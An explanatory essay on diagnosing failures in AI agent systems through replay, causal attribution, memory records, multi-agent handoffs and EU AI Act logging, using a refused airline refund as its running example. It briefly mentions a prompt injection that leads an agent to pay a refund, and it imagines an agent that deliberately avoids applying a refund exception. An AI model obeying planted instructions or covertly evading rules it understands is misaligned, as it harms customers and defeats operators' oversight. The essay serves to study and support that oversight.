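Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The November assessment dealt with more sensitive material, and METR had seen more. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion,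 and readers without access can't judge which interpretation is better.

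## Why can a correct explanation of the model fail to explain the system?

Suppose an investigator had the model's weights, activations and raw chain of thought, and a perfect method for reading them, all of which outside evaluators usually lack. The investigator could describe exactly how the model arrived at its output and still not know why the airline refused the refund. The model is only one part of the system that produced the refusal, and the fault may lie in another.

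The table lists four possible causes of the same refusal. In each row, the account of the model is true.

| Actual cause | Correct account of the model | What the account misses |
|---|---|---|
| The search returned last year's refund policy | The model read the policy and applied it properly | A newer policy allows the refund |
| The booking tool returned the wrong fare class | The model applied the rule for that fare class | The ticket was refundable |
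| The router chose the small model | The small model overlooked the bereavement exception | The large model would have found it |
| A filter replaced the reply | The model approved the refund | The passenger received a refusal |

When given the outdated policy or the wrong fare class, the model worked correctly, so the explanation identifies the fare rules as the cause. A careful investigator might notice last year's date on the policy, but the activations could not reveal that the airline had a newer version and never added it to the search index.

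The router's choice to send bereavement cases to the small model looks like a weakness in that model. The airline might spend weeks rewriting the small model's instructions when it only needed to send those cases to the large one. In the filter example, the explanation covers why the model gave an approval, but the filter kept the passenger from seeing it.

### Changing one part and running the case again

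Replay can find all four causes. The effect of a component c, such as the policy page, is the difference that changing it makes to the refusal rate over many runs:

effect of c = P(refusal | case as recorded) − P(refusal | same case with c changed)

The following numbers are invented, with 200 runs of each version.

| Version of the case | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 184 | 92% |
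| With the current policy | 22 | 11% |
| With the large model | 180 | 90% |
| With the filter off | 186 | 93% |

The policy's effect is 81 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The estimated effects of the router and the filter are smaller than their margins of error, so these runs don't show that either one has an effect. Ten runs of each version would still be enough to detect an effect as large as the policy's, but could easily miss one of 20 points.

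The unchanged case also needs rerunning. In this example, it ends in a refusal only 92% of the time, so another passenger with identical facts would occasionally have got the money.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) defines five changes that an investigator can make at any step of an agent's run: resample the model's decision, force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on. An investigator can supply the current policy by replacing a tool result and test the router by switching the model. Testing a filter that acts after the model would require another kind of change.

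Shah mainly wants to find the step at which a run went wrong. In Shah's running example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call is the harmful action, but it only carries out a decision the agent has already made. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) makes the same general point, that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that most affected the outcome.

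Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. If the investigator redraws the order lookup, the agent has to decide again too, so even a harmless lookup seems to affect the outcome. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference, after which the agent is committed. This rule found the right step in a simulated three-step run with a known answer, which is a much easier test than a real agent.

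However, redrawing decisions wouldn't find the outdated policy. The model would refuse nearly every time it read that page, so the decision would seem to make little difference. Redrawing finds choices by the model that turned out badly by chance, but an investigator has to replace the inputs to find faults in the inputs themselves.

A full rerun may also diverge from the original for reasons unrelated to the change. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids this by keeping the run fixed up to one decision, editing only the model's input text at that point, and comparing samples of what the model does next. This takes less compute than a full rerun, but it measures the effect on one decision rather than on the final outcome.

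### When two faults are each enough

Now suppose the search returned last year's policy and the booking tool returned the wrong fare class. Either error alone is enough to cause a refusal. These refusal rates are invented too.

| | Wrong fare class | Correct fare class |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's policy | 95% | 93% |
| Current policy | 94% | 8% |

Correcting both the policy and the fare class lowers the rate by 87 points, but correcting only the policy lowers it by 1 point, and correcting only the fare class lowers it by 2. An investigator who tested one part at a time would conclude that each was harmless.

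In the *but-for test* of causation, we change one thing and ask whether the outcome would still have happened. The test fails under *overdetermination*, when several causes are present and each is sufficient. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of two arsonists who drop matches in a forest when one match would be enough to start the fire. Neither arsonist passes the test, but each is a cause of the fire under a broader definition called *actual causality*.

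The but-for test also fails when one cause produces an outcome that a backup cause would otherwise have produced, which philosophers call *preemption*. Suppose the airline's filter blocks every approval above $500. The model refuses the refund because of last year's policy, so the filter has nothing to block. If the investigator supplies the current policy, the model approves the refund, but the filter blocks it. The passenger is refused either way, so last year's policy again seems harmless.

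*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses Joseph Halpern's definition of causation, which handles this case by letting the investigator change the suspected cause while holding other parts of the system to what they actually did. In the recorded run, the filter let the reply through. If the filter is held to that behaviour and the current policy replaces the old one, the result is a refund. The old policy therefore caused this refusal, and the filter would have caused the next one. This test requires a log of what the filter did.

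SHAP's method of sharing credit also applies to the two errors in the table. The old policy adds 85 points if it is the first error and 1 if it is the second, so its share is the average, 43. The wrong fare class adds 86 or 2, so its share is 44. Shah uses the same method for the opposite situation, in which a failure occurs only when two bad steps are both present. Fixing either step prevents the failure, so testing them one at a time attributes the whole failure to each. In Shah's simulation, the two steps received shares of 0.44 and 0.45.

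The shares are nearly equal in both situations, but the airline needs different repairs. It must fix both errors if either one alone can cause the failure, but just one if the failure occurs only when both are present. The full table of rates is more useful than the shares because it distinguishes the two situations.

Testing every combination can take too many runs. Four parts with two settings each have 16 combinations, which takes 3,200 runs at 200 runs per combination, and ten parts have 1,024 combinations. It takes fewer runs to correct every suspected part at once and, if the refusals stop, put each error back on its own. Any error that brings the refusals back is sufficient to cause them. This method can miss failures that need several errors together, so the investigator may still have to test some pairs.

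Real agents can have duplicate sources of information. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it navigated live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. The researchers added noise to the model's internal representation of the list to see whether its choice depended on it. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same value. It recovered the value from its action history, and corrupting the list didn't change its choice.

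### Do citations show which documents mattered?

Many systems that retrieve documents also cite them, but a model can produce an answer by one process and choose the citation by another. If the refund agent writes "No refunds after travel [2]", an investigator would naturally start with passage 2, though that passage may not have influenced the answer. If the passage supports the answer but didn't influence it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

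Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this by giving a model five passages and asking it to answer with one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from one of the model's sentences into a passage it had not cited for that claim, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the Ledger article was still among the passages.

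On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the planted words moved 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of citations. On a set based on web pages, they moved 2.9%. The Wikipedia result is the share of citations that four words could move, though Khan and Bhuyan describe it as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. A citation that stayed in place might still be unfaithful, and one that moved doesn't show that the original citation was wrong.

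The researchers' main improvement on an earlier study by Wallat and colleagues was a control without planted words. The control mattered most when they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited that passage somewhere in every new answer, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. With the planted words, it did so in 79% to 90% of new answers, so that high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

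Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. They found no sign that the training made citations more faithful, and one agent did slightly worse. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. A large one was unlikely because the reward didn't depend on the citations.

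van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped activations between the two runs to see which ones changed the model's tendency to cite. Much of the decision seemed to depend on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The activations where the model wrote the answer were not among the most decisive. Strengthening the components involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. A developer could therefore make a system cite more often without making it rely more on its documents.

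They argue that nobody can judge whether a citation is faithful from inputs and outputs alone. That seems too strong, since planting words exposes some unreliable citations from outside. An investigator can also remove a passage and check whether the answer changes, which is how *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) scores retrieved documents. But this test can miss a passage the model used, because the answer stays the same if the model also learned the fact in training or if a second passage repeats it.

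The investigator could edit the passage, changing a refund deadline from 30 days to 90, and see whether the agent's answer changes to match. If it does, the model uses what the passage says about deadlines, at least when the passage contradicts its other sources. This test should work fairly well for an airline's own rules, because the model is less likely to have a strong memory of them than of a famous film.

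### What a replay needs

A useful replay depends on what the operator saved. The investigator needs three things in particular:

- **Tool results.** The booking may have changed since the refusal, so looking it up again could return something different. Using stored results also stops the replay from paying real refunds. But a changed run may make a query that the original never made, and then the investigator needs a copy of the database from that day or a realistic simulation.
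- **Versions.** These include the model, system prompt, document index, router and filter. If the airline has since updated its filter, a replay with today's filter tests a different system.
- **Control over randomness.** Tools can behave randomly as well as models, for example by timing out. The investigator has to reproduce this randomness or average over enough runs.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how easily a replay can fail to match the original run. The researchers saved snapshots of a simulated environment in 24 states and continued from each one with a fixed script in place of a model. The tools failed at random, at a rate of either 5% or 20%. Five restored copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate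 and in 20 at the higher one.

The snapshots didn't record the program's position in its stream of random numbers. Every copy started from the same wrong position, so comparing copies with each other couldn't reveal the error. Restoring the position made all 24 states match the original. The final grade was the same in every run, so checking outcomes would also have missed the error. The test didn't include a model, so we can't tell how much such an error would change an agent's behaviour.

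Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure how well an unedited replay matches the original run before drawing conclusions from an edited one. This measurement is not reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed. Batching and rounding may make an exact match impossible for a hosted model, but researchers can still check whether the original and restored systems produce similar rates over many runs.

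Where a replay starts also matters. Suppose the agent misread the rules, cancelled the passenger's return flight and then refused the refund. If the investigator corrects the misreading in the text but starts the replay after the cancellation, the agent has the correct reading but the flight is already cancelled, a combination that could never have occurred. To measure the full effect of the error, the investigator has to start the replay before the cancellation.

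Some methods avoid these demands by predicting what a rerun would do. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces one step of a failed run and checks whether the new run succeeds. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures this way, but on three of its four benchmarks it predicted the outcome because it had no way to execute the rest of the run. It also counts a step as responsible if any of three replacements leads to success, which can blame the wrong step. For example, replacing the airline agent's last step with an approval would always "repair" the refusal, whatever caused it.

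The logging required the agent to write its steps in a structured form. Before repairs, it solved 75.0% of school maths problems, compared with 88.1% for a model that reasoned freely. A system that is easier to replay may therefore perform worse, although repairs made up the difference in this case.

### The Vector Institute's comparison

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of single predictions with explanations of whole runs. It concludes that attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME work for single predictions but can't reliably diagnose failures in agents, while explanations based on traces can.

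For the single-prediction task, two simple classifiers decided whether job advertisements were for IT jobs. The researchers changed the inputs slightly and checked whether the explanation still ranked the words in the same order. A logistic regression based on word frequencies scored 0.86 and a small neural network scored 0.61, where 1 means the same order. Even on this task, the stability of the ranking depended on the model.

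The agent experiments used 50 airline customer-service tasks from TAU-bench Airline and 33 web tasks from AssistantBench. Without seeing whether the run had succeeded, GPT-5 read each trace and judged whether the agent had violated any of six rubrics, such as choosing the right tool or keeping consistent track of the state of the task. On the airline tasks, it found inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

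The headline ratio comes from few runs. The percentages fit 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the study elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. With the first set of counts, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for a single rubric, and about 15% of the time for at least one of six independent rubrics. The pattern didn't repeat on AssistantBench, where the ratio was 0.90, but this is very weak evidence because only two runs succeeded there.

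Chaduvula and colleagues write that inconsistent tracking "reduces success probability by 49%", but they measured only a correlation. Hard tasks may cause agents both to lose track and to fail. Similarly, GPT-5 found incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%) on the airline tasks, but this doesn't show that misusing tools helps agents succeed. The researchers suggest that these were minor errors from which agents recovered. They also acknowledge that their method supports mainly correlational conclusions.

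Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in their own analysis of attacks on agents. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. The result therefore mostly reflected the benchmark's design, rather than agents trusting these responses too much.

Another weakness is that the Vector Institute's researchers didn't compare the labels from GPT-5, the model judge, with known causes, so we can't tell how often it was right. Shah reports that on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, the best method found the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time. Newer models may well do better, and choosing a rubric is easier than finding an exact step.

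The two kinds of explanation also served different purposes. For job advertisements, the researchers tested whether an explanation stayed the same when the input changed. They did not report this test for the agent traces. They applied SHAP to the agents only through a separate model that predicted success from GPT-5's six labels. SHAP could rank those labels by their influence on the prediction, but it had no access to the tool results or the order of events, so it couldn't have located an error in a particular run. The study shows that an investigator can't use a ranking of features to find out what went wrong in a failed run, but it doesn't measure how well reading the trace would work instead.

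### The argument for explaining the whole system

*From Models to Systems* (Roth, Edwards et al., January 2026) calls for explanations of which tools a system used, how it used them, and how the results influenced its behaviour. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi et al., January 2026) argues that even good explanations of every component may not be enough to explain a failure.

A correct explanation of the model can fail to explain the system partly because explanations of different components come in different forms. An investigator might have a map of important pixels from an image model, attention weights from a language model and a log of tool calls, with no common scale for comparing them. Errors also take time to surface. A mistake in reading a scanned ticket might affect the agent's reasoning two steps later, then its choice of tool, and cause a visible failure only after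 seven steps. In a busy system, the records of many users' requests also overlap, so the investigator has to work out which ones belong to the failed case.

Replay handles the problem of different forms fairly well, because it measures every component's effect in the same unit, the change in the outcome rate. It also captures delayed effects if the run continues to the end. An identifier on every log entry would help separate overlapping requests, but two requests that compete for the same resource could still affect each other.

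Zhu and colleagues go further and argue that SHAP's way of sharing credit can't work for a system's components. It requires measuring performance with every subset of components, and an agent that can't perceive anything has no performance to measure. This is a good objection to removing components, but the investigator can replace them instead. The refund system works with either policy and either fare class, so every combination in the earlier table has a refusal rate. The objection is stronger for components with no sensible replacement, such as an agent's only planning module.

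They also describe system failures as emergent, meaning that no sum of component explanations can account for them. The refused refund doesn't support a claim that strong, because an investigator who knows that the index was out of date and that the model applied what it read can fully explain the refusal. That explanation includes the model's part along with facts about the other parts. In *AI Agent Systems*, Xu (2026) gives a more modest version of the advice, to evaluate an agent "as a system, not a model".

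### What traces and replays leave out

A trace records that the agent read the policy, checked the booking and refused, but not why the model went from one step to the next. The chain of thought may include a reason, though Zhu and colleagues warn that a persuasive reason isn't necessarily the real one.

Replaying a case can test whether something influenced the decision without relying on what the model wrote. Suppose the agent's stored notes include "has asked for refunds before" and its chain of thought discusses only the fare rules. If deleting the note lowers the refusal rate from 60% to 35%, the note influenced the decision. But the investigator has to think to test that note, and a long case contains thousands of details that could matter.

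Intent is harder to establish. One agent might refuse because it misunderstands the bereavement exception, and another because it understands the exception and avoids applying it. If both refuse in every version of the case that the investigator tries, replay can't distinguish them. Clearer wording might fix the first agent, but the second would probably find another way to avoid paying. Evidence from inside the model could help distinguish them. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the auditors could see from the trace that the model had ignored a tool's answer, but they used its activations to investigate why.

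Aghzal and colleagues' study of web agents shows both the value and the limits of internal evidence. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the agent tried to use a page element that wasn't on the list of available elements. The logit lens suggested that this happened because the model had often settled on a plan, such as searching, that the website didn't support. A probe could predict these errors before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the errors but spoiled 7% of valid actions.

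However, the researchers couldn't trace the errors to a few components. Their best attempt to strengthen some parts of the network and weaken others fixed only 8.9% of the errors. The probe was also sensitive to how the software around the model formatted the actions. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the probe's accuracy and its power to correct errors fell substantially. An airline that changed the format of its booking results could weaken a probe in the same way without changing the model's weights.

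Replay and some interpretability research both work by changing one part and observing the result. Van Dort and Heuss did this inside the network, by swapping activations between two runs. When a system refuses a refund, testing the larger parts of the system first is usually a better use of time, because the airline can then see what to fix. If the system still refuses with the right policy, the right booking data, the large model and no filter, the cause is probably in the instructions or inside the model.

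## What happens when a system keeps memories or is made of many agents?

Replaying a case can expose faults in an agent's inputs, such as an outdated policy. Some inputs come from the system's own earlier runs. If the airline's agent keeps notes on passengers, a note from March can determine whether a passenger gets a refund in May, and the trace of the May chat will contain the note but not the events behind it. When several agents share a case, one agent's trace may likewise lack the events behind its inputs, because the agent may see only what the previous one passed on.

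### Four ways to carry information forward

| What the system keeps | What an investigator can read | What is lost | Tools that need refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Everything in the saved text | Activations, unless the same weights are available to recompute them | None |
| Text summaries | The summary | Whatever the summariser left out | None |
| Vectors that the model reads directly | Nothing without a special tool | The wording | Probes and tools that turn activations into text |
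| Updates to the weights | Changes in behaviour between saved versions | Which chat taught the model what | Probes, their thresholds and sparse autoencoders |

Full transcripts preserve the most, but fifty old chats of 4,000 tokens each would give the agent 200,000 tokens to process before it reached the new request. A summary takes much less processing, and anyone can read it. Existing probes still work on a summary because it enters the model as ordinary text. But a probe for bereavement won't detect one that the summariser left out.

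Many systems already store vectors, but only as an index to text. The software converts each note m and the new request q into vectors, and retrieves the notes with the highest similarity, often calculated as

similarity = q·m / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

The model then reads the notes themselves, but the vectors determine which notes it sees. If the software supplies only the best match, the model will see a bare label that scores 0.62 instead of a fuller note that scores 0.58.

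Taylor warns of a different design, in which future systems store the memories themselves as vectors. An investigator could delete one of these vectors and replay the case to see whether it mattered. Testing a small correction, such as adding a missing reason, would be much harder because the investigator would have to express it as a vector. The investigator could train probes on the stored vectors, but would have to recheck the probes whenever the model changed. Such a memory would also remove any fixed limit on how long a chain of reasoning could continue without appearing in text.

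### Learning while in service

A system could also carry information forward by updating its weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, the model in use is no longer the one its developer evaluated.

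This would make a refused refund harder to investigate because there would be no note to read or delete. The training that caused the refusal might not even have been about refunds. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what a model already knew. An agent that learned from thousands of baggage complaints could forget the bereavement exception.

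Saved versions of the weights would help an investigator find when a behaviour changed. Suppose the airline's supplier saves one version a day for 180 days, and the agent began refusing a certain kind of case during that period. The investigator runs the case on the middle version, then on the middle version of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Eight rounds are enough to find the day, if the behaviour changed only once. But that day's training may have used 10,000 chats. To find the ones responsible, the supplier would have to retrain from the previous version with some of the chats left out, and each chat might have contributed only slightly to the change.

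Storing every version also takes a lot of space. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of daily versions would need 73 terabytes. Probes would also need regular checks, because ordinary fine-tuning spoiled many of those in Duan's tests.

AISI's survey treats changes in memory and learning as one of the main ways oversight could weaken. In its ratings, "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance, and the highest severity means a source of oversight would be substantially compromised with no clear fallback. The memory ratings are for designs that mostly aren't in use yet, so they are weaker evidence than measurements of existing models.

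Two of the four expert disagreements that UK AISI highlights affect how much unreadable memory would matter, though none is specifically about memory. Experts disagree about whether monitoring and blocking a system's actions will be enough to prevent harm. If it will, an operator can tolerate memories it can't read. Relying on this seems optimistic at the refunds desk, because an unfair refusal is an ordinary action. Experts also disagree about how much to trust tests that try to provoke misbehaviour before release. Updating the weights after release would give further reason to doubt those tests, because they were run on an earlier version of the model.

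UK AISI advises developers to keep memory in text where possible, and to save enough logs to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. It adds that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some of these could be lost without anyone noticing.

### A label without its reason

Text memory can fail too. Suppose a thief uses a passenger's card to buy a ticket, and the bank reverses the payment. The passenger explains this to the airline's agent in March, and the software stores the note "High-risk customer: payment reversed after card theft". In April the software shortens old notes to save space, leaving "High-risk customer". In May the passenger asks for a bereavement refund, which the fare rules leave to the agent's discretion, and the agent refuses.

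The trace of the May chat contains no obvious error. The agent read the right policy, the booking tool returned the right fare class, and the chain of thought might discuss only the fare rules. An investigator who suspects the note can replay the case with different versions of it. Suppose the agent refuses 88% of the time with the current note, 30% with no note, and 33% with the original March wording. With 200 runs of each version, the last two rates are too close to tell apart. The label therefore increased refusals because the reason was missing from the note.

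The investigator can also rerun the April step. If the software drops the reason in 40 of 100 attempts, the fault probably affects many other passengers, and correcting one note won't fix it.

All this depends on the airline having kept more than the current note. The next table lists the fields that a record would need.

| Field | What it would reveal in this case |
|---|---|
| Source chat and passage | The passenger reported a card theft |
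| Dates of writing and editing | The label rests on events from two months earlier |
| Earlier versions of the note | The April edit removed the reason |
| Model version and instruction behind each edit | Why the software produces bare labels |
| Search query, results and scores at each reading | Why the agent received this note and not others |
| Runs in which the note entered the prompt | Which other decisions may need review |
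| Authoritative source for the claim | The payments database lists the passenger as the victim |

If the airline deletes chats after 30 days but keeps the notes, the first field will point to a deleted chat by the time of the refusal. If privacy rules require the deletion, the airline could delete the label at the same time or keep a short extract of the chat that supports the label.

Some developers already design memory systems to be traceable. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (2026) claims that a user or compliance officer can find out what the system retrieved for any response, which query retrieved it, how it was weighted and why. Its developers have run the system since May 2025 but haven't yet tested it on a benchmark. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* asks, for each memory operation, who decides, which component acts, where the data is stored and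 which source is authoritative.

An authoritative source matters because old memories can be worse than none. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a test in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent with no memory scored 0.31, while an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21. An agent that used the newest entry when entries conflicted also scored 0.21.

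*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) points out that memory could also make agents safer, because people can't watch everything an agent does and a well-structured memory could be more useful and accessible than a simple log. Such a memory does seem better for finding things quickly. But a memory that a model writes for its own later use will tend to keep what helps with the task, as the April note shows, so it can't replace a log that the software writes automatically.

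### How errors pass between agents

Suppose the airline divides the work among three agents. An intake agent summarises the passenger's message, an eligibility agent applies the fare rules, and a reply agent writes to the passenger. The passenger writes that they flew to a funeral last week and asks for the bereavement fare. The intake agent passes on "Requests partial refund for completed travel". The eligibility agent correctly finds that completed travel doesn't normally qualify, and the reply agent explains the rule.

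Someone who read each agent's work separately could approve all of it, because the summary is true, the rule is real and the letter matches the decision. The investigator can see the fault only by comparing the message the intake agent received with the one it sent. A bereavement probe could help, because it should activate in the intake agent but not in the eligibility agent. If the two agents use different models, each needs its own probe.

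The Australian research organisation Gradient Institute says that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Its report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), lists misinterpretation and lost information among the ways communication between agents fails. If each handoff between agents preserves a necessary detail 95% of the time, independently of the others, the detail survives five handoffs only 77% of the time.

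Errors can also spread between agents without being passed in a message. Zhu and colleagues describe systems in which specialised agents contribute to a shared store of knowledge. A false entry in that store can mislead an agent that never communicated with the one that wrote it, so reading all the messages won't reveal the connection between them.

These messages are in text. If the agents exchanged vectors instead, the investigator couldn't see whether the bereavement had been lost in the handoff or had reached the eligibility agent and been ignored, and those faults need different repairs. The agents' hidden computation would also form one longer chain, with no readable message in between. Saving the vectors would still allow replay, and a developer could require each agent to send a text copy as well. But the receiving agent would act on the vectors, so someone would have to check that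 the copy matched them.

### Locating the agent or step at fault

Reading every handoff manually is slow, so researchers are trying to automate *failure attribution*, which means finding the agent and step responsible for a failed run. In the usual setting, described in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), a method receives a transcript of n steps and must select one of them. In the "high-risk customer" case, the method can select the step that used the note, but it can't select the correct answer, an edit from April, because that edit isn't in the transcript.

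Researchers also define the responsible step in different ways. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive error:

t* = min { t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success }

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the point at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

In the three-agent example, correcting the intake agent's summary would have led to a refund, so the intake agent is at fault under the first formula. But the eligibility agent could still have opened the original message. If its decision is final, failure became inevitable only when it refused the refund, so the eligibility agent is at fault under the second formula. Two methods could therefore attribute the same failure to different agents and both be correct by their own definitions.

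When two errors are each enough to cause a failure, correcting only one does not prevent the failure, so the first formula may find no responsible step. *ASCon* (2026) labels every faulty agent, its faulty steps and the kinds of failure involved, so it does not need to find a single cause. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that attribution can also cover a whole causal chain. A chain is usually more useful than one step to an airline deciding what to repair.

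Studies report *step accuracy*, the share of runs in which a method finds the exact step, and *agent accuracy*, the share in which it identifies the right agent. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve. If five agents each take ten turns, a random guess identifies the right agent 20% of the time and the right step 2% of the time.

The best method that Shah cites on the Who&When benchmark had a step accuracy of about 14%. In *StepFinder*, Taiyu Zhu (2026) has since reported better results on the same benchmark with a small specialised model, which took 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model. The model gives each step an error score and adjusts it for the step's position in the run. The adjustment may help partly because mistakes in the benchmark tend to occur at certain points, which might not be true of an airline's own runs. A method can also improve a good deal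 on 14% and still be wrong most of the time.

The test data is another limit. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a set of 184 failed runs that two agent systems produced with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. At an accuracy of 14%, a set of that size gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Current agents work for much longer and probably fail in different ways, and existing methods get worse on long traces, according to *DCFA* (2026).

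MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that when METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 very long transcripts from the OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident, their AI analysts repeatedly left out evidence, and major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

### Tools for the people who run agents

Automatic attribution is unreliable, so people still do much of the work. In *XAGEN* (December 2025), Wang, Koh and colleagues described a tool to help with this. They first interviewed 12 practitioners at a multinational organisation, including seven developers and two subject specialists with little AI expertise. One practitioner couldn't tell whether the fault lay with an agent or with the ordinary code that processed its output before the next agent received it. Another could check four servers by hand but didn't know how to check 50 agents.

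XAGen turns the raw log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. Users can comment on any output, edit the agents' instructions and run the system again. A language model also scores each task's output 1 if it meets the requirements, 0 if it doesn't and 0.5 if that is unclear. The flowchart shows the average score over past runs.

Eight people from the organisation tried XAGen on two systems that the researchers had deliberately made to work badly, one for designing a web page and one for academic writing. They also tried raw logs combined with AgentOps, a commercial monitoring product, and rated XAGen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked XAGen's flowchart best and found its comment feature least useful, perhaps because each session lasted only 20 minutes.

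This is evidence that users preferred XAGen, but not that they found more faults with it or found them faster. Wang, Koh and colleagues didn't measure either, but plan to. The judge may also miss faults in handoffs, as reviewers do when they check each agent separately. Its prompt contains the task description, the expected output, any expert comments and the answer, but no separate field for what the agent received from earlier agents. If the intake agent's task was to summarise the request in one line, "Requests partial refund for completed travel" would probably pass.

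*Position*, a paper by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a broader approach called ATLIS, which combines five layers of interpretability with five stages of deployment. The layers cover areas such as behaviour, internal mechanisms, coordination between agents and safety. An operator would run lightweight monitoring all the time and use more resource-intensive methods only when the risk justified them.

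In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a system's referrals to palliative care begin to drift from what they should be. The behavioural layer flags the drift, the middle layers trace it to how the system weights its memories and to a handoff between agents, and the safety layer checks the limits and brings in a clinician. Zhu and colleagues argue that methods focused on the model would miss this problem because it develops through interactions over time and doesn't appear in any single output.

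The argument is plausible, and the "high-risk customer" case has the same structure. But ATLIS is a proposal, and the palliative-care case only illustrates it. The case assumes that the lightweight monitoring detects the drift and that the deeper layers then find the right cause, but current attribution methods are bad at finding the right cause. A fair test would plant known faults in a system's memory and handoffs, as the XAGen study did in its agents' instructions, and compare how many of the faults investigators find with ATLIS and with an ordinary trace.

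## What must be recorded and disclosed for a system to be explained?

An investigator can replay the refused refund only from records the airline kept, and better analysis can't recover missing ones. In the European Union, the AI Act requires some systems to keep logs, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Neither law addresses whether the agent's written reasoning is worth reading, which depends on the model's developer. Several groups want developers to publish more about this.

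### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. AI in products such as medical devices can also count as high-risk if the product is covered by a safety law listed in Annex I. Three articles matter most for explanation.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
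| 12 | The provider, which supplies the system | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | The provider | Deployers can understand the system's output well enough to use it properly |
| 86 | The deployer, which uses the system | A person affected by a decision can get an explanation of it |

All three apply to the system rather than the model. A company that sells a credit-scoring system has to build in logging even if another developer made the model. But the company can log only what it receives, which usually excludes the model's raw chain of thought.

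The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to cover events that help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system once it is on the market, and check how it operates in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which reference database it checked, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. A similar entry showing which policy index the refund agent searched could expose an outdated policy. For all other high-risk uses, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

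The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model and giving datasets and training runs unique identifiers. An investigator could then trace a decision to the version of the model and the data behind it. Deployers must keep their logs for at least six months, according to a draft compliance document from the company BAUER GROUP, also titled *Record-Keeping*.

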